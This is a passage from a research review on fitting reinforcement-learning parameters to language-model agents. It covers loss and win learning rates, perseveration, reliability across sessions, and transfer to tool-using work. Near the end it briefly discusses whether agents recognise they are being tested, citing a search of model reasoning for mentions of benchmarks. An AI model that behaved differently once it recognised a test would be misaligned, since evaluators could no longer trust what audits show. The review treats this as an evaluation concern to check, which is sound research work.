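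DeepSeek's α+ is hard to separate from its β. In the two-rate model, α+ drops from 0.42 under the fixed schedule to 0.14 under the random one, so DeepSeek seems to learn much less from wins when switches are unpredictable. But β rises from 3.3 to 7.5, and the log odds of repeating a choice after a first win, βα+, fall only from 1.4 to 1.1. The α+ estimates are also uncertain, each with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1, several times that for the other two agents. In the counterfactual model, DeepSeek's α+ is slightly higher under the random schedule than under the fixed one.

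Wang and colleagues compared how well the two models fit but don't report the scores, so readers can't tell from their paper which set of estimates to prefer. Schaaf and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices, and neither fit clearly better. When they simulated 100 learners on this task, the counterfactual model recovered both learning rates well, but the correlation between true and recovered κ was close to zero. The average κ over 200 runs may still be accurate, because the simulation tested only how well fitting the model distinguishes individual learners.

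This matters because the remedy depends on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent that learns too little from losses be made to explain what each loss implies about the current state, and that an agent that lowers the value of the option it didn't choose be made to evaluate that option on every trial. For DeepSeek, both models support the first remedy. For Gemini, the case for the second remedy depends largely on κ.

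The estimates of α− are much more consistent. In all four fits, Gemini has the highest α− of the three language models and DeepSeek has the lowest, never above 0.03. An auditor could therefore report with some confidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changes its choices after losses in this task. Estimates of the optimism bias are less reliable because they also depend on α+.

### Habit as a rival explanation

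Neither model has a term for perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, so their agreement is weak evidence about that tendency. DeepSeek repeated its choice after 96.5% of losses under the fixed schedule and after more than 93% of wins. Winning or losing made almost no difference to whether it repeated its choice, as would be true of a purely habitual agent.

The two-rate model can represent such a habit only through its learning rates. With α+ at 0.42 and α− at 0.03, a few wins bring a planet's value close to 1, and losses barely lower it. If the other planet is still at 0, a β of 3.3 then gives a 3.4% chance of switching on each trial. DeepSeek's actual lose-shift rate was 3.5%. So the near-zero α− may show that DeepSeek ignores losses, or it may be the closest this model can get to an agent that repeats its choices.

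The same ambiguity affects the confirmation bias that Schubert et al. and Hayes et al. found when the prompt also showed the unchosen machine's payoff. Sugawara and Katahira also tested people on this version of the task. The apparent confirmation bias disappeared, as the optimism bias had, once the fitted model included a habit that builds up gradually.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models agents' choices in games where they share resources. It estimates what an agent values, how strong its habit of repeating actions is, how often it makes choices unrelated to value, and how precisely it picks the best action. This joint model predicted new choices better than restricted versions did. Wang and colleagues warn that a high β in their own fits may reflect repetition that their model leaves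 out, and that claims about determinism hold only relative to a class of models.

### β at its ceiling

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, by the same three researchers, drew a firmer conclusion from a high β. They tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two-armed bandits with fixed payout rates, using 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four sampling settings. Their model had one learning rate and a β capped at 5. When both arms paid out 25% of the time, every group estimate of β was above 4.998. When one arm paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, every estimate was above 4.98 except Gemini's at a temperature of 2, which was 0.93. About 2% of the answers in that condition were invalid.

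An estimate at its bound is usually a warning sign, and some arithmetic suggests that the limit did distort these estimates. The researchers rule this out and read them as "genuine over-determinism in policy". With wins scored as 1 and misses as 0, a planet that gives a win 25% of the time has an average value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is 0, the fitted model with a β of 5 would stay only 78% of the time. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of misses. To stay that often with the same gap in values, the fitted model would need a β of about 14.

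The later reversal study allowed higher values of β, and the estimates reached 7.0 to 8.5 for the three newer models under the random schedule. Outcomes in that study are two units apart instead of one, so these values correspond to 14 to 17 on the earlier study's scale. The earlier study's limit of 5 was almost certainly too low, and the low learning rates from the same fit (0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets) may be distorted too.

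Raising the limit would not show whether the agents follow small value differences very strictly or just repeat their choices. In their closing suggestions, the researchers propose adding perseveration, a tendency to repeat choices, to test whether a misspecified model causes the ceiling. With equal planets and the strictest setting, each model chose a single planet 80% or more of the time in at least 90% of its runs. An agent that strictly follows value would do this after an early lucky win, while a habitual agent would do it even without one.

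The study's data can probably show whether agents that stick with one planet are following learned values or habit. In the model, both planets start at 0 and a miss counts as 0, so a planet that has never produced a win keeps the same value as an untried one. Until its first win, an agent that follows learned values should therefore choose at random, however high its β, while a habitual agent would keep choosing the same planet. About a quarter of the runs that stick with one planet should begin with five misses in a row, which is plenty for a comparison, but the published averages don't separate these runs from the rest.

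**Why the two parameters had different reliabilities.** The researchers also calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) for each parameter:

ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance)

An ICC near 1 means that the measurement reliably distinguishes individuals. With runs as the individuals, the ICC was high for the learning rate and near zero for β when the planets were equal. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.01 for both parameters. If learning rates differ between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.96. If the limit squeezes the β estimates together, so that their standard deviation between runs is only 0.001, the ICC is 0.01. The β estimates would be extremely repeatable, but their ICC would be low because the runs barely differ.

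The high ICC for the learning rate across runs doesn't show that the language model itself has a stable learning rate, because runs of one model differ mostly by luck, such as which planet happened to give a reward first.

### When the best-fitting model behaves like a different agent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, ran into both problems, near-identical runs and learning models that fit badly. In their main game, the agent plays an employee who works or shirks while an employer, played by an algorithm, decides whether to inspect. There are 150 rounds. The researchers fitted three learning models:

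- *Reinforcement learning* tracks only the payoffs of working and shirking.
- *Fictitious play* tracks how often the employer inspects.
- *Influence play* also allows for how the agent's own choices change what the employer expects.

The researchers then ran each group's best-fitting model through the game by itself. In the "predicts first" rows, they prompted the agent to predict the employer's move before choosing.

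| Agent | Best-fitting model | Works: actual | Works: simulated | Switches: actual | Switches: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, predicts first | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicts first | Influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
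| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicts first | Influence play | 23% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked only 1.4% of the time, but its best-fitting model worked two thirds of the time when simulated. The model was selected because it best predicted each choice from DeepSeek's real history, which consisted almost entirely of shirking. DeepSeek hardly ever experienced the payoff from working, so its choices give very little evidence of how it would respond to that payoff. A model with a constant rate of working would have easily reproduced the 1.4%, but it predicted the individual choices less well. The learning rate fitted to DeepSeek here therefore describes an agent that behaves nothing like it.

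Asking for a prediction raised DeepSeek's switching rate from 0.4% to 39% and changed the best-fitting model. For Gemini, no learning model beat the constant rate until the researchers added this request. When two prompts lead to different best-fitting models, an auditor can't directly compare their parameters, because a learning rate for payoffs and a learning rate for the employer's behaviour are different quantities.

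In people, the fitted parameters were related to behaviour as the theory predicts. People with a higher fitted weight on the employer's expectations switched more often and earned more. Sohail and colleagues found weaker and incomplete versions of these relationships among runs of each language model. The runs were nearly identical, with an estimated variance close to zero, so there was little variation to correlate with behaviour. The researchers consider these results interpretable only for people.

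The researchers used this sameness in a second game, rock-paper-scissors. People played three opponents in turn, but each language-model run faced only one. The researchers therefore joined three runs into one artificial participant, which they could not have done with blocks from different people. Shuffling which runs were joined did not significantly change the estimates.

### What repeated measurements show

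Human results indicate how much reliability to expect. Schaaf and colleagues had 47 people repeat the reversal task after five weeks. They also simulated learners whose parameters stayed the same, to estimate the highest reliability the task could give. The table gives intraclass correlations (ICCs) from hierarchical fits.

| Parameter | People, five weeks apart | Simulated stable learners |
|---|---|---|
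| Two-rate model: α+ | about 0 | 0.58 |
| Two-rate model: α− | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two-rate model: β | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Counterfactual model: α+ | about 0 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual model: α− | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Counterfactual model: β | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual model: κ | about 0 | 0.09 |

The same people's scores on a short personality questionnaire had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.93. The lose-shift rate, counted directly from the choices, had an ICC of 0.54, which was about the same as for α− in the two-rate model and higher than for α− in the counterfactual one. The ICC for β in the two-rate model also depended on the estimation method, dropping from 0.61 to near zero with maximum likelihood. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that these tasks and models can't yet characterise an individual, although they may detect differences between groups.

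α+ is the less stable learning rate in people, as it is in the three language models. One likely reason is that a learner usually stays after a win, so large and small updates lead to the same choice. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports a similar gap, with an ICC of 0.53 for the loss rate and 0.23 for the win rate. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports an exception. When 57 people repeated a task after at least ten days, their punishment learning rates correlated negatively between sessions (−0.45), while the other parameters were fairly to highly reliable.

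People also change between sessions in ways that a language model with fixed weights does not, such as getting better with practice. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and a repeat three days later. Schaaf and colleagues found that stressed participants learned more from losses in their bandit task, though not in the reversal task. A language model starts each run with an empty history, so a second set of 200 runs with the same version and prompt should give the same averages, apart from sampling error. *From Prompts to Constructs (2025)* adds that repeatability is nearly perfect at a temperature of 0, but this setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

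For an audit, it is more useful to calculate reliability with the agents as the individuals and the conditions as the sessions. Using the estimates from the reversal study, with the two schedules as sessions, the ICC for α− is above 0.99 in both learning models. The ICC for α+ is below zero in the two-rate model and 0.97 in the counterfactual one. These figures are very rough because there are only three agents, but they measure whether the differences between agents persist when the conditions change, which is what an operator would want to know.

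### Rewordings and updates

Wang and colleagues varied only the labels and their order, leaving broader rewording to future work. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of rewording, though it uses one-off gambles instead of a learning task. They gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. They asked each question 50 times and tried 68 changes to the text. Some changes only rephrased the gamble, while others added a true or irrelevant sentence, for example that a financial adviser would review the answer.

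For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the indifference point moved by less than 0.01 tokens across these texts, leaving out the most variable fifth. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by about 0.9 tokens. Showing all the offers together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.5. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures measure spread, so higher values mean less stability.)

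Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' stability to the fact that they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. A learning task has no equally simple formula, particularly when the payoffs change without notice, so an agent whose choices between gambles don't change with the wording could still respond to losses differently when a learning task has a different cover story. The results do show that an auditor can't assume all frontier models are equally sensitive to wording.

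Providers can also update a model without notice, as Lin warns. Wang and colleagues and Sohail and colleagues both accessed DeepSeek's model as "deepseek-chat", which has no version number, whereas the name "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" includes a date. Announced upgrades can shift a measured tendency. On the gamble, the indifference point rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1. Smaller updates may have no visible effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites personality scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo that stayed stable for about four months across two versions.

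The effect of a model update is easy to confuse with the effect of prompt wording. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling (2026)* compares two prompts, one used in April 2026 and the other in June. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, since the deployed models may have changed in between. Alternating the two prompts on the same days would have avoided this problem.

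### Checks that expose each fault

Habit is the fault most likely to mislead an operator about α−. An auditor can start by comparing how often the agent repeats its choice after wins and after losses, then add a perseveration term to the model and see whether α− rises. Language models also allow a more direct test, because the auditor controls the history. The auditor takes a few dozen recorded histories, turns wins into losses and losses into wins without changing the choices, and samples the next choice from both versions. The agent's responses to the two versions should differ if it learns from outcomes, but not if it acts purely from habit.

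If the estimate of β is at its upper limit, the auditor can double the limit and refit the model in minutes. If the estimate rises with the limit, it shows only that the agent is more consistent than the model allows, and the auditor should report the observed stay rates instead.

To deal with **dependence on the fitted model**, the auditor needs a prediction that every candidate model can make, such as the chance that the agent leaves an option when three losses in a row follow a long series of wins. Gemini's two sets of learning rates look incompatible, but they might predict similar chances. If so, the auditor can report the prediction and leave out α+. Otherwise, the auditor can tell which model is closer by looking at what the agent did in histories where this sequence occurred.

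To test whether a parameter depends on the schedule, the auditor needs a second schedule, preferably one that switches at fixed times. Measures of persistence should count only switches after which the old option is worse.

Having a fitted model play the task alone can reveal that it doesn't behave like the agent, even if it fits the agent's choices. Sohail and colleagues accepted a model's switching rate only if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages fell within 0.05 of the real average. GPT-5's best-fitting model failed this test, although it reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned. An auditor could use the same rule for the lose-shift rate, with a narrower margin for an agent like DeepSeek, whose lose-shift rate is itself below 0.05.

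Model updates are the easiest fault to detect. The auditor saves a few dozen fixed histories and samples the agent's next choice from each one many times at the start of the audit, at the end, and again before the operator relies on the results. If the choices have clearly shifted, the estimates describe a model that is no longer running.

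## Testing whether the parameters forecast behaviour in deployment

An auditor can test fitted parameters on unseen choices in the same task, on the same task under a new schedule, on a different task, or on real work with tools. Operators need a forecast about real work, but most published tests cover only unseen choices in the same task.

### Unseen choices and new schedules

Kwon and colleagues split each person's 90 choices in a reversal task by time, fitting the parameters to one half and testing them on the unseen choices in the other. To score well, the parameters must still predict choices after further reversals. This split suits agents well because it also tests whether the parameters remain predictive once the record in the agent's input has grown long.

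Fitted models often pass such tests, but sometimes only against a weak baseline. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of polite speech to language models' answers. The fitted model predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. In a learning task, a much stronger baseline is to predict that the agent will repeat its last choice. In the reversal task with planets E and V, this rule would correctly predict more than 93% of DeepSeek-V3.2's choices between one switch of the odds and the next, although it involves no learning.

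The repetition rule fails when it generates a whole run by itself, and a far more elaborate model can also do poorly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports a test in which Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices, played a reversal task by itself. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

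To test whether the parameters forecast behaviour under a new schedule, the auditor fits them on one schedule and uses them to predict behaviour under another. Wang and colleagues fitted their fixed and random schedules separately and did not use one to predict the other, but their averages allow a rough test. All three agents stayed with the old planet about 40% to 50% longer under the random schedule, although each agent's α− in the two-rate model was almost the same under both. An auditor who knew only the fixed schedule and relied on α− would therefore have forecast no change, but would have put the three agents in the right order. Some of the increase comes from how the researchers counted, so the forecast error may be smaller than it looks.

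### A forecast for the failing command

The two-rate model can forecast how many failures in a row it takes before an agent gives up on a command. Score a success as +1 and a failure as −1. Let the command start with a value of 0.6, which is the average outcome of something that works 80% of the time, and let the alternative stay at 0. After n failures, the command's value is

V = 1.6(1 − α−)ⁿ − 1

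and it reaches 0 when

n = ln(1/1.6) / ln(1 − α−)

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the estimates of α− from Wang and colleagues' random schedule. It also shows the results when the alternative starts at −0.6, the average outcome of an option that works 20% of the time. The next column gives a forecast made without a learning model, by dividing 1 by the lose-shift rate. This is the average number of failures before a switch if the agent is equally likely to switch after each failure. The last column shows how many trials the agents actually stayed with the old planet.

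| Agent | α− | Failures until the values meet | The same, alternative at −0.6 | Failures from the lose-shift rate | Trials observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.030 | 15 | 46 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.112 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.259 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The estimates of α− correctly predict that DeepSeek is by far the slowest to leave. They also predict that GPT-5.2 should take 2.5 times as long as Gemini, but the observed ratio is 1.1. Changing the starting values would not remove this error, because the predicted ratio is ln(1 − 0.259)/ln(1 − 0.112) whenever both agents start from the same values. The lose-shift rate, which is 0.21 for both agents, correctly predicts a near tie.

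This is a poor result for α−, because the estimates came from the same runs whose persistence they were used to predict. But the formula simplifies a lot, so the learning model may not be the only cause.

The formula assumes that the agent always picks the option with the higher value. With the fitted β, noise makes the agent leave somewhat earlier, after about 9 choices on average for DeepSeek, 4 for GPT-5.2 and 2 for Gemini. The formula also assumes that every choice of the old planet fails, but 20% still win. If we include those wins and the fitted α+, the average value reaches 0 after about seven trials for GPT-5.2 and two for Gemini, so the predicted gap remains. DeepSeek's average value never reaches 0 and levels off at about 0.09.

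The observed counts can also continue past the end of a stretch and, under the random schedule, include returns to a planet that was already the better one. Such returns can't happen under the fixed schedule, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini are nearly tied there too, at 7.3 and 7.2 trials. The most likely cause is therefore the learning model, which has no term for habit and applies the same α− to every loss, whether or not the loss suggests that the planets have switched.

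### Whether parameters carry over to a different task

Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of people. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* compares three tasks that the same participants did in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each butterfly prefers, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time, while the other was always empty. The boxes swapped roles without warning. In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

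The average α− was 0.62 and the average α+ was 0.77 in the box task, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 in the button task. Part of this difference probably comes from the fitted models, since the button-task model had a separate component for working memory. Still, the parameters varied more between tasks than between people, so an α− of 0.1 means little unless we know which task it came from.

An operator choosing between agents might only need the agents' ranking on a parameter to stay the same from the test to deployment. In people, rankings carried over only for some parameters and only between similar tasks. α+ and decision noise in the butterfly task weakly predicted the same parameters in both the box and button tasks, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.28. The box and button tasks have less in common with each other, and neither parameter carried over between them. For α−, the relationship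 between those two tasks was slightly negative (−0.12) and just short of statistical significance.

The researchers checked whether poor estimation could explain why people's learning rates did not appear stable across tasks. They simulated learners who kept the same parameters in all three tasks, then analysed their choices in the same way as people's. For these learners, each parameter's estimate in one task predicted its estimate in the others, so the method could have detected stable learning rates in people if they had existed.

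A better explanation is that the tasks call for different reactions to losses. In the button task, a loss always means that the choice was wrong. In the box task, the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so one loss is only weak evidence of a wrong choice. People with a higher α− did better in the button task and worse in the box task. A failing command can resemble either task, depending on the error, so a single α− can't describe the right response to both kinds of failure.

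Measuring a parameter well in one task doesn't ensure that it generalizes to another. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Nearly all the parameters recovered well, and their average reliability over two weeks was 0.64 when the researchers estimated both sessions together. But parameters with similar roles in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The strongest correlation, between two inverse temperatures, was 0.23, or 0.35 when the researchers fitted the two tasks jointly. Only two of the tasks had learning rates, and one of those two had poor reliability, so the study is better evidence about β than about α−.

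Pike and colleagues also compared the parameters with questionnaires about mood and motivation, which is roughly the human equivalent of comparing an agent's parameters with its behaviour in deployment. They had predicted that people with more symptoms of depression would have a higher learning rate for punishment. The correlation was 0.07 and not significant. The few correlations they did find were around 0.1.

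Pooling several tasks gives more reliable measures. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, had 175 people do three bandit tasks twice, six weeks apart. The most reliable measure of exploration in a single task was how often a person switched options. Its reliability was between 0.56 and 0.69, higher than for any fitted parameter. Its correlations between tasks were between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.12 to 0.39 for directed exploration. Witte and colleagues then simplified the learning models and extracted a factor common to the three tasks for how closely people's choices followed the estimated values. This factor correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions.

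Estimates for language models have also varied between tasks, as Claude v1.3's optimism bias did. But an auditor can give the same model dozens of different tasks, so pooling estimates across tasks should be easier for agents than for people.

### Asking the agent how it would respond

A questionnaire would be easier to run than any of these tasks, but in people it would measure something different from what the tasks measure. Witte and colleagues found no significant correlation between their pooled exploration measures and how exploratory people said they were.

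A further problem with language models is that their answers depend on the prompt. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review psychological testing of language models in *Large language model psychometrics* and note that this sensitivity makes it harder to assume that the models have stable traits. An agent could describe itself as quick to abandon a failing approach under one system prompt and as persistent under another, and the operator might be unable to predict its behaviour from either answer.

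In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six language models a memory store and a way to message the operator, but no task. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent tested its own forecast. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored notes. This is a single case, and Szeider also cites an experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour could. Self-forecasts may therefore have some value, but an auditor would have to test them against actual behaviour.

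Szeider suggests that the study's results could serve as a baseline for predicting how agents behave when recovering from errors. Some models behaved consistently across their three runs, with GPT-5 and o3 always setting themselves projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always reflecting on its own nature. But the study doesn't test whether a model that sets itself projects handles errors differently from one that reflects on its nature.

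### Real work with tools

None of the studies described here fits a learning model to an agent's choices in a small task and then compares the fitted parameters with the same agent's behaviour when it uses tools. The closest is *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), which builds reversals into a realistic agent program but fits no parameters.

In the main experiment, four language models did scheduling work inside Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program. They had three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time. The working group could change without notice at three points over 90 turns, and calls to the other groups returned only a failure message. After each change, Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group, then multiplied these shares to get a score between 0 and 1.

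GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 on average but completed 69% to 100% of its turns, depending on the sequence of changes. It usually called the group that worked together with one or both of the others. The audit's learning models allow only one choice at a time, so they could not represent this strategy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay with it, whether or not that group still worked.

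Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure.

| Agent | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek scored far higher than GPT-5.5 without the instruction but lower with it. An auditor who tested these agents without the operator's system prompt could easily recommend the wrong agent.

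In an experiment reported in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents spent up to 100 steps exploring three text environments without a task. The researchers then compared how well a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, did tasks in those environments with and without the benefit of that exploration. Ineffective exploration sometimes made its performance worse than no exploration. The study measured exploration by coverage, meaning how much of an environment the agent explored, rather than by a fitted parameter. It also used the same environments in both phases, so it doesn't test whether a slot-machine result carries over. Exploration can also change with training. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% when the researchers trained it to complete tasks.

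### What deployment changes

A bandit task doesn't include the error messages that usually explain failures in real work. Forecasts from bandit tasks are therefore most plausible for tools that report a failure without explaining it, as in Ye's experiment.

Outcomes in real work can also be late or ambiguous. An edit may pass all its tests but cause a fault a week later, or it may repair three functions and break a fourth. The learning model takes one number as the outcome of each choice, so the auditor has to decide how to score such edits, and the fitted parameters will depend on that decision.

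The options are also less clearly defined. If an agent reruns a command with a longer timeout, the auditor could count this as repeating the choice or as switching. An agent that tries many small variations of a hopeless command would look rigid under the first rule and flexible under the second.

A deployed agent may choose what to work on, whereas a bandit task supplies the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 trials, the player picked one of six potions to attempt, then picked the ingredients and saw whether the recipe was right. The 175 human participants explored and learned gradually, in varied ways. Most of the five language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur) either kept brewing a potion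 they had already solved or performed surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model differed little. Written reasoning, or a prompt describing the human participants, helped only slightly.

An agent that keeps returning to a solved problem rarely fails, so its α− hardly affects what it does. The operator would be left with unfinished work, and an audit of responses to failure would miss the problem. Molinaro and colleagues caution that their findings still need confirmation in applied settings. They checked one change of setting by having GPT-5.4 play the original version of the game on a screen, as people had, and their conclusions stayed the same.

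The program around the model also matters, particularly if it summarises old history. Ye's experiment doesn't cover this, because no run was long enough to trigger summarising. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that the set of tools changes behaviour too. In its software repair tests, richer sets of tools raised success rates but made agents less likely to investigate their surroundings. Adding an editing tool made one model 14% to 48% less likely to use a planted solution it had discovered. The test also has to use the same reasoning setting as deployment.

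Finally, an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Ye searched two models' reasoning for explicit mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo. This is fairly reassuring for simulated office tools, but a choice between two slot machines is much easier to recognise as an experiment.

### Grounds for optimism

Fitted parameters can respond sensibly when researchers change something with a known effect. Murthy and colleagues gave language models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. The model picks one of eight remarks. The fitted model gives each remark u a utility

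U(u) = ω_inf·U_inf(u) + ω_soc·U_soc(u) + ω_pre·U_pre(u)

and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(βU). The three weights describe how much the speaker cares about being informative, about making the listener feel good, and about appearing to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way.

Prompting models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or kind shifted their fitted weights in predictable directions, and by more than the weights shifted in people with the same goals. The researchers also refitted the weights at intervals while they trained two open models on human or synthetic preferences. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method. A developer could use such measurements to catch an unwanted change before releasing a model.

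An auditor could run the same kind of test on α−. One prompt would tell the agent that losses are mostly bad luck, and another that a single loss usually means the better option has changed. α− should be lower under the first prompt, while α+ should differ much less between the two. If α− doesn't change, or if both learning rates change together, α− probably doesn't measure sensitivity to punishment in that agent. Passing the test would make α− easier to interpret, but it wouldn't show that α− forecasts behaviour in another task.

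A different approach is to fit the parameter in the working environment itself. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, extend the softmax rule to tasks in which each action changes what the player can do next. For player j in situation s, the probability of action a is proportional to

exp(β_j·A(s, a))

where A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the average of the available actions, on a scale shared by all players. A neural network learns A from everyone's logs, with a penalty when its values contradict the known rules of the environment. Each player then gets a single number, β_j, for how consistently they choose the better actions. The method can also show which steps had the most influence on a player's estimate.

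In logs from AQUALAB, an educational science game, players with a higher β_j earned more reward, completed more of the game and worked more efficiently. An auditor could try the same model on logs of agents repairing software, which would avoid the need to generalise from slot-machine tasks to real work. However, Xu and Ji tested the model on human players and simulations, not on language models, and the positive results come from the same logs used to estimate β_j. The parameter measures how good an agent's choices are, not how quickly it learns from failure. An agent with an unusual but sound strategy could get a low score, because the method scores every agent against one shared set of values.

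### How to validate the forecasts

A validation study should start from the behaviour the operator cares about. For the failing command, researchers could inject faults into repair tasks, as in *Knowing When to Stop*, and record how many calls each agent makes after it has enough evidence that the fault is permanent, and how often it gives up on a fault that would have cleared. Using both measures prevents an agent from scoring well merely because it always stops early.

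The researchers should register their forecasts before running any agent on the repair tasks, along with the rule that converts α− into a number of failures, including the starting values and what counts as a switch. For the three agents in the reversal task, the forecasts from α− miss the observed persistence by an average factor of 3.2 if the alternative starts at 0, but only 1.6 if it starts at −0.6. The forecasts from the lose-shift rate miss by a factor of 1.7. An auditor who chose the starting value after seeing the results could therefore make α− look either much worse than the lose-shift rate or slightly better.

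The sample size for this test is the number of independent agents, not the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between forecast and behaviour, a study needs about 29 independent agents. For a correlation of 0.35, the highest that Pike and colleagues found between two tasks, it needs about 62. Ten language models in three agent programs make 30 combinations, but these are not independent because each model appears in three of them. When researchers test forecasts for a given model, they should therefore hold out all the combinations that use it. The programs should differ in their tools, their system prompts and whether they summarise older history.

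The most important baseline is the lose-shift rate, which can be calculated from the same small task's data. Another is a general capability score. In Ye's experiment, the two models that scored highest on a public capability index were also the two that improved substantially with the added instruction, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. If such a score forecasts persistence as well as α− does, the operator can skip the small task. The researchers could also ask each agent to predict its own behaviour and score that prediction alongside the others.

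The researchers should decide in advance what counts as failure. One reasonable rule is that α− fails unless its average error on held-out models is at least 10% smaller than the lose-shift rate's. The 10% is arbitrary, but a fixed margin stops them from presenting a trivial improvement as a success. If α− fails but the lose-shift rate still forecasts better than assuming that every agent is average, the small task is useful and the learning model is unnecessary. If neither beats that assumption, the operator shouldn't use the small task to choose an agent.

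## Examining the network's internals instead

DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed with the same planet after almost every loss, and its choices couldn't show whether it discounted the losses or was repeating itself out of habit. If it discounts losses, any estimate of the planet's value inside the network should hardly fall after a loss, whereas under habit the estimate could fall a long way without changing the choice. An auditor could check this because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

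A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called *activations*. In a mechanistic audit of learning, the auditor would search these activations for signals that track the value of each option, the prediction error after each outcome, and the agent's uncertainty. The auditor would then change a signal while the model runs and check whether the agent's choices change as expected.

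The simplest search tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. An auditor could train one to predict which planet has won more often recently, then test it on runs that were not used in training. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights also define a direction in which the auditor can push the activations.

### Signals that resemble prediction errors

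The most direct evidence comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They looked for a *temporal-difference (TD) error* in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. This extends the prediction error to tasks in which one choice leads to another:

δ = r + γV_next − V

Here V is the estimated value of the choice just made, V_next is the value of the best choice available afterwards, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In a bandit task nothing follows a choice, so δ is r − V.

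In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned no points, then chose left or right again for points. It did 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. Llama often learned the best route, but the 8B version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model, which updates values using δ, described Llama's choices better than a version that ignored later rewards (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 versus 2,864; lower is better).

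A model that only repeated past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. This doesn't rule out habit, because the researchers presumably used a fixed strength of repetition. If they had fitted it, the model could have matched chance with a strength of zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

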